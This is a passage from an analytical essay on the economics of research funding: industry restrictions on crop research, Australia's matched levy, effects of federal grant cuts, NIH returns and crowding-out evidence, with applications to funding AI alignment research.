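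For example, Ken Ostlie, an entomologist and one of Sappington's co-authors, had to stop a study of corn and rootworms when the seed company Syngenta withdrew its permission, according to The New York Times' *Crop Scientists Say Biotechnology Seed Companies Are Thwarting Research*. Scientific American's *Do Seed Companies Control GM Crop Research?* reported that the scientists' spokesman, Elson Shields, thought companies also judged whether a researcher was "friendly" or "hostile" to the technology.

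The restrictions also affected regulation. The EPA asks panels of independent experts for advice on these crops, but a scientist who had signed an agreement to get seed could look tied to the industry. The agency therefore excluded many of the people who knew most about the insects.

Sappington and colleagues accepted that companies had legitimate worries that competitors might copy their technology and that campaigners might seize on a badly designed study. They also insisted that the existing public research was of high quality. They objected to agenda capture, but their evidence was the scientists' own experience, and nobody counted the experiments that were never run.

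The companies responded fairly quickly. In June 2009, the American Seed Trade Association brought both sides together in Ames, Iowa, and drafted principles that its executive committee approved in September. Under the principles, a company signs one multi-year agreement with a university, whose scientists can then do most kinds of research without asking permission. This includes comparing yield and effectiveness and studying how the crops affect pests and the environment, but not breeding from the seed or analysing the patented genes.

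The association couldn't force its members to comply, partly because of competition law, and the companies refused to remove the ban from the bag. The companies also disagreed about whether the principles allowed scientists to breed resistant insects in the laboratory, as they often do to learn how resistance might develop in the field. Two large companies said informally that the principles allowed this, and two others said they didn't. In May 2010, Resilience's *Companies put restrictions on research into GM crops* (2010) reported that companies had made concessions but that researchers still found them reluctant to allow independent studies.

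AI researchers who work under a company's terms of service face a similar problem, but a promise not to sue would help them less, because the company can also close their accounts. A scientist with a bag of seed had the whole product, so the law was the main obstacle. Agreements that cover a whole university would still save AI researchers a lot of negotiation. These agreements would need to specify which experiments they allow and include every major developer, because one company's refusal can prevent a full comparison.

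The corn scientists had asked for a stronger measure, in which the EPA would make companies lift the research ban when they registered a crop. A regulator can do that only if companies need its approval to sell the product, and most governments have no such power over AI models.

### Australia's matched levy

Farmers gain a great deal from research, but their organisations rarely make it a priority. Pardey and Smith say that American farm groups always pick direct payments over research when asked to choose. This makes some sense for their members, because a payment arrives this year and goes entirely to the farmer, while research takes years and much of its benefit goes to shoppers through lower prices.

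Australia uses a levy to make farmers share the cost of research. Producers pay a small charge on what they sell, the government matches the money, and a joint body chooses the projects. Suppose 10,000 wheat growers would gain A$30m in total from a project that costs A$10m. Each grower would gain A$3,000 but would prefer to let the others pay. With a compulsory levy, each pays A$1,000, or A$500 if the government matches it.

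The match probably matters, since American law also lets producer groups impose compulsory charges for research and promotion, but King and colleagues say these have paid for very little research. They report that Australia's levy and its newer royalties on improved crop varieties seem to have strengthened private support for research and made it more efficient and better coordinated. The royalties help breeders earn money from crops whose seed farmers can save.

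Recent national figures fit that account, though they can't show that the levy was responsible. ABARES, the government's agricultural statistics bureau, forecast total funding of A$3.0bn for 2024–25 in *Agricultural research and development (R&D) investment in Australia*. Since 2005–06, private funding has grown by 4.2 percent a year after inflation and public funding by 1.4 percent. The public sector is still the largest funder on the bureau's revised figures, although AgTechNavigator's *Private sector ramps up Australia's agri R&D funding as government investment declines* reported in December 2025 that companies and other private funders had overtaken it.

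These totals don't show which projects the levy pays for, and its design gives some reason for concern. Growers have much more reason to choose research that raises yields or cuts costs than to study a fertiliser that pollutes a river downstream, or a crop that nobody in Australia grows yet. Because the government matches whatever growers contribute, public money can go to the same kinds of research unless the government's representatives push for something else. A levy on AI companies would raise the same question of who chooses the projects.

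## University laboratories that lose federal money and gain company money

Farm research shows which subjects gain and lose when the funder mix changes, but not whether the same scientist would do different work for a different funder. To find out, Babina, He and colleagues (2023), in *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, followed individual researchers at 22 American universities before and after their funding changed. When researchers lost federal money, they published fewer papers, were less likely to join a high-tech start-up and took out more patents, some of which went to the companies that had paid for the work.

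### Sudden cuts in narrow fields

The study links several kinds of records from 2001 to 2017. The universities' accounts list everyone on a research grant's payroll, from professors to undergraduates, and name the funder. Tax and census records show where each person worked, and databases of patents and biomedical papers show what they produced. On average, about 80 percent of a researcher's funding came from the federal government and 13 percent from private sources, which include non-profits and companies.

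The federal government divides its grants among more than a thousand programmes, each tied to a field such as cardiovascular disease. Babina and colleagues found 61 programmes whose money fell by at least 40 percent in one year, after two fairly stable years, and later recovered. The average fall was about half. The researchers then compared changes among roughly 1,300 people who had relied mainly on one of these programmes with changes among 16,700 who had relied on programmes that never had such a cut. For example, if papers per person fell from 10 to 8 in the first group and rose from 10 to 11 in the second, the estimated effect of the cut would be a loss of three papers per person.

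This is closer to a causal test than comparing papers by sponsor, because no sponsor selected the affected researchers. Their funding changed because of budget decisions in Washington that seem to have had little to do with them. Often an agency had raised one programme's budget and cut others to pay for it.

Several checks support this reading. Before the cuts, the two groups' funding and output followed similar paths. The cuts had much smaller effects on patents by people who had recently won a grant and didn't need a new one yet. Companies in the same fields showed no change in patents or start-ups, so the cuts probably didn't coincide with a field running out of ideas.

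However, the study tests the effect of losing federal money, which isn't quite the same as the effect of changing funders. Affected researchers' federal funding fell by 28 percent and their total funding by 14 percent, so they had less money overall as well as a different mix of sources. Private funding rose by 29 percent in fields where it was already common, a result of borderline statistical significance. The private share of the average researcher's funding rose by only 3 percentage points.

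### Fewer papers and start-ups, more patents

| Outcome, per researcher per year | Usual level | Change after the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of working at a brand-new high-tech firm | 0.23% | down 0.18 points (about 80%) |
| Chance of being an inventor on a patent | 0.23% | up 0.26 points (roughly double) |
| Biomedical papers | 0.30 | down 0.05 (15%) |
| Basic papers only | 0.085 | down 0.022 (26%) |
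| Papers that later patents cite | 0.043 | up 0.012 (29%) |

The lost papers were mostly basic research and tended to be often cited. The number of applied papers hardly changed. Professors account for the fall in papers, while the fall in start-ups is clearest among graduate students and postdoctoral researchers.

Some of these estimates are uncertain. At the usual rate, 1,300 people would produce only about three start-up jobs a year, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the decline runs from about 13 percent to more than 100 percent. The overall fall in papers is no longer statistically significant once the calculation allows for people in the same field or department having good and bad years together, although the falls in basic and highly cited papers remain significant.

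The cuts seem to have led to more patents of roughly the usual quality. Babina and colleagues describe the extra patents as lower in quality because most of them had few citations, but by their figures this was true of about 65 percent of the extra patents and 68 percent of all patents in the sample.

### Who owns the results

After a cut in federal funding, the number of patents owned by companies rose by more than twice its usual level. A company that owned a researcher's patent had also funded the research in over 40 percent of cases, compared with the 1.6 percent expected by chance.

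A federal grant generally leaves researchers free to publish or commercialise their results, while a company contract can restrict both. Larry Page and Sergey Brin developed Google's original search method as students on a federal grant, and could build a company on it partly because the government claimed no rights to it. By contrast, an industry contract at NYU's medical school gives the sponsor ownership of the results and treats them as confidential. Harvard's standard contract gives a sponsor the option to negotiate an exclusive licence even on patents that Harvard keeps.

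Babina and colleagues consider two simpler explanations and find that neither fits well. If the cuts had only made researchers less productive, patents should have fallen too. If the cuts had only pushed researchers towards applied work, start-ups should have increased. Ownership could explain both results, because a company that pays for an idea wants to patent it and doesn't want the inventor to start a rival.

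Company ownership of patents probably explains only part of the fall in start-ups. Companies own only about one in eight of the extra patents, although licences could give sponsors control of more. Fewer start-ups may also have formed because potential founders had left their universities. After a cut, researchers were about 30 percent less likely to work at a university, and a student who leaves early has less time to develop an idea worth building a company on.

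Company money can also change how academics approach a subject. AcaWiki's *Industry collaboration and theory in academic science* summarises a 2006 paper by the sociologist James Evans on scientists who study *Arabidopsis*, a small plant that biologists use as a standard test species. Evans expected companies to care little about theory, and found that scientists with industry ties did more exploratory and speculative work. He wrote that industry sponsorship leads science "to know less about more". Government funding was associated with more effort to confirm and refine existing ideas, though the evidence for that was weaker.

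Evans's comparison complicates the usual view that companies narrow research. A field that depended on company money might try many new things without learning why any of them worked. Alignment researchers, for example, could end up with dozens of training methods that reduce deception in tests but no good theory of when those methods will fail. However, Evans's comparison may reflect selection, since companies may be drawn to scientists who are already adventurous.

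### A model of freedom and direction

Nelson and Arrow justified public funding by pointing to benefits of research that companies can't keep for themselves. *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008) gives a reason for university research that would hold even if companies could keep all the benefits. Scientists like to choose their own projects, so they accept lower pay at a university that lets them. A company pays more and directs them to the most profitable work.

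In the model, an idea becomes a product only after passing through a series of stages. At each stage, a company pays a wage of w_p, and its scientists always do the useful work. A university pays a lower wage, w_a, but its scientists choose the useful work only with probability a. Useful work succeeds with probability p, and success is worth V, the value of reaching the next stage. The expected value of doing a stage is then:

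in a company: pV − w_p

in a university: apV − w_a

The university is therefore the better home when

w_p − w_a > (1 − a)pV

The left side is the saving on pay, and the right side is the expected loss from scientists working on something else. V is small in the early stages, when much can still go wrong, and large near the end. So the advantage shifts from universities to companies as a project advances. Aghion and colleagues show that once a project is better done in a company, this remains true at every later stage.

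Suppose a project has three stages, each with a 50 percent chance of success, and the finished product is worth $26m. A team costs $1m per stage at a university and $2m at a company, and academics choose the useful work 75 percent of the time. The calculation starts at the last stage, because the value of each stage depends on the next.

| Stage | V | Value in a company | Value in a university | Better home |
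|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $26m | 0.5 × 26 − 2 = $11m | 0.375 × 26 − 1 = $8.75m | Company |
| 2 | $11m | 0.5 × 11 − 2 = $3.5m | 0.375 × 11 − 1 = $3.1m | Company |
| 1 | $3.5m | 0.5 × 3.5 − 2 = −$0.25m | 0.375 × 3.5 − 1 = $0.3m | University |

A company would take over the project after the first stage but would lose money by starting it, so if no university did the first stage, the product would never exist.

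The example assumes a large pay gap. Aghion and colleagues cite a study of biologists with several job offers, which put the gap at 20 to 30 percent. With a 30 percent gap, academics would have to choose the useful work more than 77 percent of the time before a university could afford any project that a company couldn't. Aghion and colleagues think the true gap is larger, because some scientists wouldn't join a company at any salary and companies also have to pay people to direct their scientists. In AI the pay gap is much larger, though a lot of it comes from companies bidding against one another for scarce researchers.

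In an extended version of the model, scientists who ignore the main project occasionally discover a new line of research, which strengthens the case for universities. A company stops its scientists from looking, because the new line is too far from a product to justify their wages.

The model also implies that ideas should not be sold to companies too early. In one example, a project has eight stages, and the first three belong in a university. If a company takes over after the first stage, it hires fewer scientists for the next ones, and the project's chance of success falls from 7.8 to 4.4 percent. The example exaggerates this difference because it assumes that academic scientists cost nothing. *The Public and Private Sectors in the Process of Innovation*, by Aghion, Dewatripont and colleagues, later applied the model to mouse genetics and predicted that company researchers would concentrate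 on late-stage projects that lead to patents.

A company could promise its scientists some freedom to choose their own research. 3M and Google have let some employees spend a day a week on their own interests. But a manager who grants this freedom can withdraw it once another project looks more valuable, so scientists can't rely on it. Even a public promise may offer little protection. OpenAI publicly promised computing power to its Superalignment team, which lasted less than a year.

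### Early and late alignment problems

Adapting an existing monitor to a company's next AI system is a late-stage problem. Much of the uncertainty is gone and the benefit is close, so it would be wasteful for half the team to leave for more interesting research. Under the model, this work seems better left to companies.

Research on how people could check an AI system's reasoning when no expert can follow it is closer to stage 1. A good first result would probably lead to another hard question, and the most useful idea might come from someone who was supposed to be working on something else. Under the model, such work belongs in universities, or in non-profits that give researchers similar freedom.

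Spillovers strengthen the case. If the company in the example could keep only half of the product's $26m value, stage 2 would be worth $0.25m to it instead of $3.5m, and a university might have to carry the project through two stages before a company had much reason to take it on.

The case for university funding is weaker when academics lack access to frontier models. If academics without it had only a 25 percent chance of success at stage 1, the university's expected gain of $0.3m would become a loss of about $0.3m, and nobody would start. The calculation therefore supports university funding most clearly for early work that academics can do with mathematics or small models. For early work on a frontier model's internals, a public funder would have to obtain access as well as pay salaries.

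The model also assumes that academics keep their freedom whoever pays them. A professor whose laboratory depends on a company's grant may have to choose projects the company likes and wait for its approval to publish. The company then gets some of the control it has over its own staff while paying academic salaries, and early-stage work loses the protection that made a university the right place for it.

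### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

American universities now have a much stronger reason to seek company money. Legal Planet's *How Trump’s War on Research Hurts the US Economy* (2025), a strongly critical account, reports that by August 2025 the Trump administration had cancelled billions of dollars in university grants and proposed cutting federal research funding almost in half. Congress later rejected most of the proposed cut to the National Science Foundation, but some universities are still receiving less.

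Harvard lost more than $2bn in grants and contracts in 2025, then got much of it back after a court ruling that the government is appealing. Harvard Magazine's *As Federal Funding Slows, Harvard Invests $150 Million in Faculty Research* (2026) puts the cost of the university's research at about $1.5bn a year. Before the cuts, federal agencies provided $700m of this, foundations and companies $300m, and Harvard itself $500m. New federal funding has since fallen by about 20 percent. If the whole $700m fell by that much, Harvard would lose about $140m a year, and foundations and companies would have to give nearly 50 percent more to replace it.

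In the autumn of 2026, Harvard announced a $150m research fund, paid for with its own money. Its schools will share $100m in proportion to their federal funding and can spend it on basic research. The other $50m will have several uses, including computing and projects in neuroscience, immunology, and energy and climate. It will also support an existing programme for research likely to attract companies or philanthropists, which gave $4.9m to 20 projects in its first year.

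Most of the fund doesn't depend on finding a corporate sponsor, so it isn't a turn from public to corporate research. But one of Harvard's aims is to back fields that could attract corporate money later. If the university chooses projects partly for their appeal to sponsors, companies can influence its research before they fund any of it.

Other parts of Harvard have responded differently. *Garber Announces $150 Million for Harvard Research Amid Federal Funding Uncertainty* (Chiasson, 2026) reports that a department in the public health school considered asking health companies, including CVS Aetna and UnitedHealthcare, to sponsor research. An insurer might pay for work on preventing illness, which saves it money, but has less reason to pay for a study of how often insurers wrongly refuse claims. The Faculty of Arts and Sciences raised $100m from donors for doctoral fellowships. This probably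 protects the research agenda better than company sponsorship would, if donors don't tie the fellowships to particular topics.

Babina and colleagues' results may not predict the effects of these cuts well. The cuts they studied were narrow and brief, so affected researchers could approach private funders while most of their colleagues still had federal grants. If many universities approach the same companies at once, each will probably get less money on worse terms.

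The 1970s may be a better guide to a broad and lasting cut. Under political pressure, the US military had cut its funding of university research by nearly two-thirds by the middle of that decade, and the funding never fully recovered. Gross reports in *Retreating from Science* that universities then had fewer scientists, trained fewer PhDs and produced less research. Young scientists who had relied on the money were more likely than their peers to leave, many of them for industry, where some became more likely to patent. In the most exposed areas of defence technology, the number of patents that drew on science rose at first and then declined for a long time, so the early patents alone would have given the false impression that the cuts were working.

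### AI departments

In 2004, the military research agency DARPA cut its budget for university computer science from $214m to $123m, and officials gave growing corporate funding as one reason. Nobody seems to have measured how that cut, or any later one, changed what AI departments study. Babina and colleagues' study includes computer scientists, but it takes its papers from a biomedical database, so it would miss most of what an AI laboratory publishes.

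In 2021, the US government allocated $1.5bn to non-defence academic AI research, about what Google spent on DeepMind alone, according to Chesterman and Loy's *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By 2024, companies produced 90 percent of notable AI models. Chesterman and Loy argue that universities should stop trying to compete at the frontier and concentrate on judging and checking research, and on questions that companies find inconvenient. Some of that work would still require computing power, and they see public facilities such as Britain's Isambard-AI as a partial solution.

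Patents would be a poor measure of a sponsor's influence in AI, because a company can benefit just as much by hiring the students it has funded, or by supplying credits that suit some experiments better than others. A study like Babina and colleagues' would need to track conference papers, access to models and where students go to work. The grants that the Trump administration cancelled in 2025 would make an awkward test, because it chose some of them for political reasons. A general slowdown in new awards might work better, since a study could compare researchers whose grants happened to expire in 2025 with similar colleagues whose grants ran until 2027.

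## Returns to public medical research in the United States

Universities that lose federal money do less basic research, but this harms the public only if the research was worth its cost. The best evidence comes from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds more research than any other organisation in the world. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) estimates that an extra $10m from NIH leads companies to take out about 2.7 more patents, roughly half of them for diseases other than the one the money was meant for.

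### How the funding rules create windfalls

Comparing well-funded areas of medicine with poorly funded ones would be misleading, because governments and companies both spend more where the science looks promising. The success of the leukaemia drug Gleevec, for example, may have drawn public and private money into research on how cancer cells signal to one another. Patents would then have risen along with public funding even if the funding had achieved nothing.

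Azoulay and colleagues got around this problem using a quirk in NIH's rules. NIH has 27 institutes and centres, most of which cover a disease or a part of the body. The institutes hold the money, but about 180 committees, each covering a scientific topic, judge the proposals. The committee on cell signalling reads proposals about cancer, diabetes and much else, and ranks them in one list. The cancer institute then takes the cancer proposals from every committee and funds them in order of rank until its budget runs out.

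A cancer proposal's rank therefore depends partly on how good the diabetes proposals in the same committee were that year. This makes funding close to random for proposals near the point where the money runs out. Suppose five proposals on cell signalling and five on tumour physiology fall near the cancer institute's cut-off, and each asks for $2m. With average luck, each topic would get half of what it asked for, or $5m. But the institute might fund two of the cell signalling proposals and three of the tumour physiology ones, even if reviewers gave both sets the same average score. Cell signalling would then get $4m and tumour physiology would get $6m, a windfall of $1m.

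Azoulay and colleagues calculated these windfalls for about 14,000 combinations of disease, topic and year between 1980 and 2005, using the 25 proposals on either side of each cut-off. The windfalls look like luck, because a topic that had one was no more likely to have another the next year and got no more money than usual for proposals well clear of the cut-off.

### From grants to company patents

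Azoulay and colleagues traced grants to patents through scientific papers, since papers name the grants that funded them and patents cite papers. A patent for a heart device counted towards diabetes funding if it cited a paper that a diabetes grant had paid for, however many years had passed. Of 153,076 grants, 43 percent led to a paper that a patent later cited. Fewer than 5 percent were linked in this way to an approved drug, even after 20 years.

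These links can't show whether companies would have done the same work without NIH. Azoulay and colleagues therefore also counted every company patent that cited papers on similar subjects, whoever had funded the papers. If NIH money had only replaced research that companies would have done anyway, a windfall would not have raised this total. It rose by 2.7 patents per $10m, or about one for every two or three grants. Companies did not seem to have cut back on work in other areas to produce these patents.

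The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about zero to 5.3. A second method compares changes in each area's funding without using the windfalls, and allows for trends in each disease and topic. It gives 3.2 patents, with an interval of roughly 2.5 to 4. This method does less to rule out the possibility that money follows promising science, but the two results are close enough to make complete crowding out unlikely.

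The figure also depends on how credit for a patent is divided among research areas. A patent that draws on seven areas counts as a seventh of a patent for each. Giving each area full credit, which is right if the patent would have been impossible without it, would raise the estimate for directly linked patents from about 2.5 to 18 per $10m.

Azoulay and colleagues use the windfalls to estimate that $10m produces 1.4 patents for the same disease and 2.2 for others. These add up to more than the overall estimate of 2.7, so their ratio is a better guide than the totals. The second method gives 2.7 and 2.3. For instance, a cancer institute might pay for a study of cell division in frog embryos, and the results might help people working on regrowing damaged tissue. *NIH funding helps generate private-sector patents* (2017) describes an earlier study by Azoulay, Danielle Li and Bhaven Sampat, in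 which "basic" grants led to patents about as often as "applied" ones.

Public money draws companies into a disease area, but much of the benefit appears in other areas. This limits how well a government can use it to correct companies' choice of diseases.

Azoulay and colleagues also put a rough value on the research. They estimate that $10m of funding leads to about 0.007 of an approved drug. With average lifetime sales of $3.47bn per drug, that comes to $23.4m in sales, or $2.34 for each dollar of funding. The calculation does not discount for the years between the grant and the drug. If the gap were 15 years, a discount rate of 5 percent would reduce the $2.34 to about $1.13. Sales are also a poor measure of a drug's worth, because they don't subtract the company's costs and they leave out any benefit to patients beyond the price.

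Some valuable research is never linked to a patent. *National Institutes of Health Funding for RNA Vaccine Research* identified 178 NIH grants, worth $1.65bn, with 2,342 publications but no linked patents. Clinical trials and treatment guidelines cited about a third of those publications.

### If NIH had been 40 percent smaller

In 2025, the Trump administration proposed cutting NIH's budget by about 40 percent. Congress refused and provided $47.2bn for 2026, slightly more than the year before, according to *John Edward Fogarty*. The administration has since requested $41bn for 2027.

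Azoulay, Li, Sampat and Matt Clancy identified which past research a cut of that size would have removed. MIT News' *How federal research support has helped create life-changing medicines* describes their method. They used reviewers' rankings from 1980 to 2007 to find the 40 percent of funded research with the lowest priority, which they called "at risk". They assumed that every institute would have taken the same 40 percent cut, which *Study* calls a big simplifying assumption. They then looked for this research in the patents of 557 drugs approved between 2000 and 2023. Good Science Project's *What if NIH Had Been 40% Smaller?* (2025) gives the counts.

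| Link between the drug's patents and NIH | Drugs | Share of 557 |
|---|---|---|
| Names any NIH grant as support | 40 | 7% |
| Names an at-risk grant as support | 14 | 3% |
| Cites any NIH-funded paper | 331 | 59% |
| Cites a paper from an at-risk grant | 286 | 51% |
| At least a quarter of citations are to at-risk research | 65 | 12% |

The finding that led most news coverage, that half of new drugs had links to at-risk research, doesn't show that half would be missing without it. Patents cite many papers. If a drug's patents cited four NIH-funded papers, and each had a 40 percent chance of coming from an at-risk grant, the chance that at least one did would be 87 percent. The actual share among drugs with any NIH citation was 86 percent (286 of 331). Removing 40 percent of grants at random might therefore have produced a similar figure. The 12 percent figure is a better guide to how many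 drugs depended heavily on this research, though some of those might still have been developed later by another route.

Other features of the study make the losses look too small. It covers only small-molecule drugs, which are mostly pills, so it leaves out vaccines and gene therapies. It also does not count grants made after 2007, discoveries that led to a drug only through further research, or the scientists who would have left the field for lack of money.

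Azoulay and Sampat have received NIH funding, and Clancy worked for what is now Coefficient Giving, so both studies come from people with a stake in research funding. Like companies, NIH can also stop outsiders from studying it, because it controls the data. According to Good Science Project, where Sampat is a senior fellow, the agency rarely lets outsiders see its review scores and can veto what they publish. Several unnamed academics said they had cancelled articles as a result.

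### The return to all research

NIH is one agency, and patents capture only some of the benefits of research. Jones and Summers (2020), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, estimate the return to all American research at once. Suppose the country stopped all research for a year and then carried on exactly where it had left off. It would save a year's research spending, about 2.7 percent of national income. But every later advance would arrive a year late, so income per person would always be about 1.8 percent lower than it would have been, because 1.8 percent is its usual growth in a year. The ratio of benefits to costs is then:

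ratio = g / (r × x)

Here g is yearly growth in income per person, r is the discount rate and x is research spending as a share of income. At a discount rate of 5 percent, losing 1.8 percent of income forever is as bad as losing 36 percent of one year's income today (0.018 / 0.05). Dividing this by research spending, which is 2.7 percent of income, gives 13.3, so each dollar of research returns about $13.

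Because the formula covers the whole economy, it includes the cost of failed projects and the benefits to competitors, customers and later researchers. Studies of single inventions usually miss some of these. But the formula assumes that research causes all growth in income per person and does so immediately, and that new ideas cost nothing to put into use. Jones and Summers relax these assumptions one at a time.

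| Change to the calculation | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|
| None | $13.3 |
| Benefits arrive after 10 years | $8.1 |
| Benefits arrive after 20 years | $4.9 |
| Count companies' net investment in equipment and buildings as a cost | $5.3 |
| Count all growth in capital per worker as a cost | $4.0 |
| Official figures understate growth by 1.1 percentage points a year | $21.5 |

Jones and Summers consider $5 a conservative estimate, but combining corrections can lower it. If half of all growth came from sources such as workers getting better at their jobs, without any research or investment, the $4.0 in the table would fall to $2, which would still make research a good investment, though a much less spectacular one.

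The formula gives an average return for all research, including work on weapons, medicines and phone apps, whoever paid for it. Clancy points out in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* that government research could be better or worse than that average. An extra dollar may also earn less than the average dollar, because extra researchers might duplicate existing work or pursue weaker ideas. Jones and Summers put the return on an extra dollar at $3.7 to $11.4, depending on how fast returns diminish. In the lowest case, doubling the research effort would produce only 17 percent more innovation.

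In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) studied government research through the budgets of five American agencies, including NIH, since the 1940s. They selected large budget changes that had little to do with the state of the economy, then followed business productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) for up to 15 years. Productivity rose after increases in civilian research, most clearly after 8 to 15 years. They found no clear effect from military research.

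They treat past research spending as a stock of capital that loses value as ideas go out of date. Civilian government research capital has averaged 3.9 percent of national output, and their estimates imply that increasing it by 1 percent raises output by about 0.06 percent. An extra dollar of this capital therefore adds roughly $1.50 to output each year (0.06 / 0.039). Across their methods, the figure ranges from $1.40 to $2.10, a yearly return of 140 to 210 percent before subtracting the value lost as ideas go out of date. Jones and Summers's comparable figure for all research is 67 percent.

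A return this high deserves some suspicion. An earlier version of the paper put it at 150 to 300 percent, so it is sensitive to method. Most of the money in the civilian budget increases went to NASA, with NIH second, so the result depends a lot on the space race and may not apply to medicine. In *The Social Returns to Public R&D* (2025), Fieldhouse and Mertens discuss a study of NASA's moon contracts that found no lasting productivity gains where the contractors worked, though it could not detect gains spread across the country. They also cite Dyèvre (2024), who used company accounts and patents and found that public research spills over two to three times as much as private research. That supports their ranking of public above private research more than it supports their exact figures.

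Some of the benefit goes abroad. In *The Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth*, De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues roughly estimate that American civilian research is worth about twice as much to the world as to the United States alone. If so, Nelson and Arrow's argument that companies underinvest in research also applies to governments that care only about their own citizens.

### Alignment research has no patents to count

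The windfall results apply most directly to alignment proposals that narrowly miss a grant. NIH's windfalls funded research that scientists had already planned, so the field did not need to attract new people. The results therefore give more reason to fund some of the 41 proposals that Britain's Alignment Project shortlisted but turned down than to expand the field rapidly, which would depend on researchers who haven't been trained yet.

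The NIH evidence also counts against funding only alignment research with an obvious use. Among grants near the funding cut-off, expert reviewers' rankings did not predict which would lead to patents, and many of the benefits were for diseases other than those the grants targeted. Similarly, a mathematical tool for checking one AI system's reasoning might prove more useful for studying how several systems interact. But NIH could spread its risk over more than 150,000 grants. A fund that makes 60 could easily have no large successes, even if its grants were as good on average.

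Such a fund would also find it harder to recognise success, because AI companies can use a published alignment method without patenting anything or saying where they got it. A funder could trace citations from developers' system cards to outside papers, and from those papers to grants, much as Azoulay and colleagues did with patents. A citation would show that a company had used a method but not that the method worked, whereas an approved drug has at least passed a trial. The funder could also compare the Alignment Project's 60 winners with the 41 that missed out, but with so few projects it could detect only a very large difference.

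Successful alignment research may prevent an accident. If no AI system seriously deceives its developer over the next decade, people will disagree about whether research prevented such deception or the danger was always small. Jones and Summers's formula doesn't help settle this because it infers the value of research from past growth, which contains no information about a disaster that has never occurred.

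Alignment research may also have a deadline. A cancer drug that arrives ten years late still helps every later patient, but a method for controlling a dangerous AI system may be of little use once somebody has released the system without it. If such a system has a 15 percent chance of arriving each year, a two-year project has a 72 percent chance of finishing in time, and a ten-year project has a 20 percent chance. Ordinary discounting at 5 percent a year would leave the ten-year project with 61 percent of its value.

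The lags in alignment could be much shorter than in medicine, since a developer can try a new method on its next model. Even so, a government that expects powerful systems soon has good reason to prefer quick projects, and those are the projects companies are most willing to fund on their own.

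## Defence and energy research: whether public money displaces private money

Public money crowds out private money if it pays for research that companies would have funded anyway, or only raises the pay of people who already do the work. Azoulay and colleagues found results in medicine that make complete crowding out look unlikely, but they counted patents, which don't show how much companies spent. Studies of defence and energy research have measured spending directly.

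### What companies do when defence budgets rise

As in medicine, simple comparisons of public and private spending can mislead, because both kinds of money may go to areas that are already thriving. Governments also support struggling industries, which can make public money seem to displace private money.

*The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) avoids this problem by using defence budgets, which depend more on wars and elections than on how a particular industry is doing. American public spending on defence research fell from over 0.8 percent of national output in the late 1980s to 0.45 percent in 2001, then rose to 0.59 percent by 2008, after the September 11 attacks and the wars that followed. Such changes affect aerospace companies far more than textile mills, which they hardly affect at all.

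For each industry, country and year, the researchers predicted defence funding by multiplying the country's total defence research budget by the industry's usual share. They estimated how companies' own research spending responded, a year later, to the changes in public funding that this prediction explained. Across 26 industries in 26 countries from 1987 to 2009, 10 percent more public money led to 5 to 6 percent more private spending. The 95 percent confidence interval for their preferred estimate runs from about 1 to 9 percent, so we can be more confident that the effect is positive than that it is large.

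Non-research military spending did not predict private research spending, which counts against the explanation that companies spent more on research because they expected to sell more weapons.

Moretti and colleagues convert their result into $6 of private research for every public dollar, but this figure deserves less weight than the percentage. It implies that companies in the average industry spend about 12 times as much of their own money on research as they get from the government, so a 5 percent rise in private spending is much larger in dollars than a 10 percent rise in public funding. In American aerospace, where the government pays for far more of the research, the same percentages give only 64 cents per dollar. A separate estimate for individual French firms is €0.85 per euro and is only borderline statistically significant.

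The same arithmetic gives an implausible answer for alignment. If governments spent $100m a year and companies $1.2bn, an extra $10m of public money would supposedly lead companies to add $62m.

The public money in this study also went to companies. When Moretti and colleagues added public funding for universities and government laboratories to the calculation, it had no significant effect on company spending. A programme for outside alignment researchers looks more like funding for universities and government laboratories. If it didn't affect company spending, that would still be a decent result, since each public dollar would add a full dollar to the field's budget.

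Public research in one country also tended to increase private research in the same industry abroad. Company research either had no clear effect on foreign competitors' research or reduced it. Moretti and colleagues suggest this may be because governments fund more basic work or require recipients to publish, which fits Nelson and Arrow's view of what companies leave undone.

### Small grants to energy start-ups

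Energy grants allow a cleaner comparison, because the US Department of Energy ranks the small companies that apply for its research money. In *Financing Innovation* (2017), Sabrina Howell compared firms just above the cut-off for a grant with firms just below it. Officials rank about ten applicants in each competition without knowing how many will win. A separate office then sets the number of winners, which averages 1.7, so a firm that comes second may win or lose for reasons unrelated to its quality.

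*Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (2014), an earlier version of the paper, found that a first grant of $150,000 raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital from 10 to 19 percent and its chance of earning any revenue from 52 to 63 percent. The effects were larger for younger firms. NYU Stern's *SBIR Grants Boost Successful Outcomes for Clean-Energy Startups* reports no measurable effect in conventional technologies such as coal and natural gas.

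Howell thinks the grants helped firms attract investors because they paid for prototypes. Oscilla Power, a maker of wave-energy devices, won a grant in May 2011 to test its design and raised $1.6m from investors that November. Its chief executive said the tests had helped. There is less support for the explanation that investors treat an award as a sign of a good firm. The officials' rankings did not predict which firms would succeed, so an award carried little information about quality. Santoleri and colleagues, who studied a different grant scheme using a similar method, found that firms given a "quality stamp" but no money did no better than others.

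Larger second grants, of up to $1m, did much less and had no measurable effect on venture capital. Almost 40 percent of the winners who could apply for one didn't, and these were disproportionately firms that had already found investors, as Howell explains in NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*. The programme also seemed to crowd out private investment among larger firms that won many awards. Each award a firm had already won reduced the effect of another on its patents by about 20 percent, according to Howell (2019) in *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*.

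Two earlier studies of the same federal programme reached opposite conclusions. Howell cites one by Josh Lerner, in which firms that won grants grew faster than similar firms, and one by Scott Wallsten, in which the grants crowded out private funding. Both used data from the programme's early years.

The design of a funding competition can matter as much as the amount of money. The US Air Force used to ask small firms for very specific things, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. After 2018 it also ran open competitions, in which firms could propose anything they thought the Air Force would need. Howell and three co-authors found that winning an open competition raised a firm's chances of getting venture capital and of selling its technology to the military, while winning a conventional one had no measurable effect on either. The open competitions attracted younger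 firms with less experience of defence contracts, but they also worked better for firms that entered both kinds.

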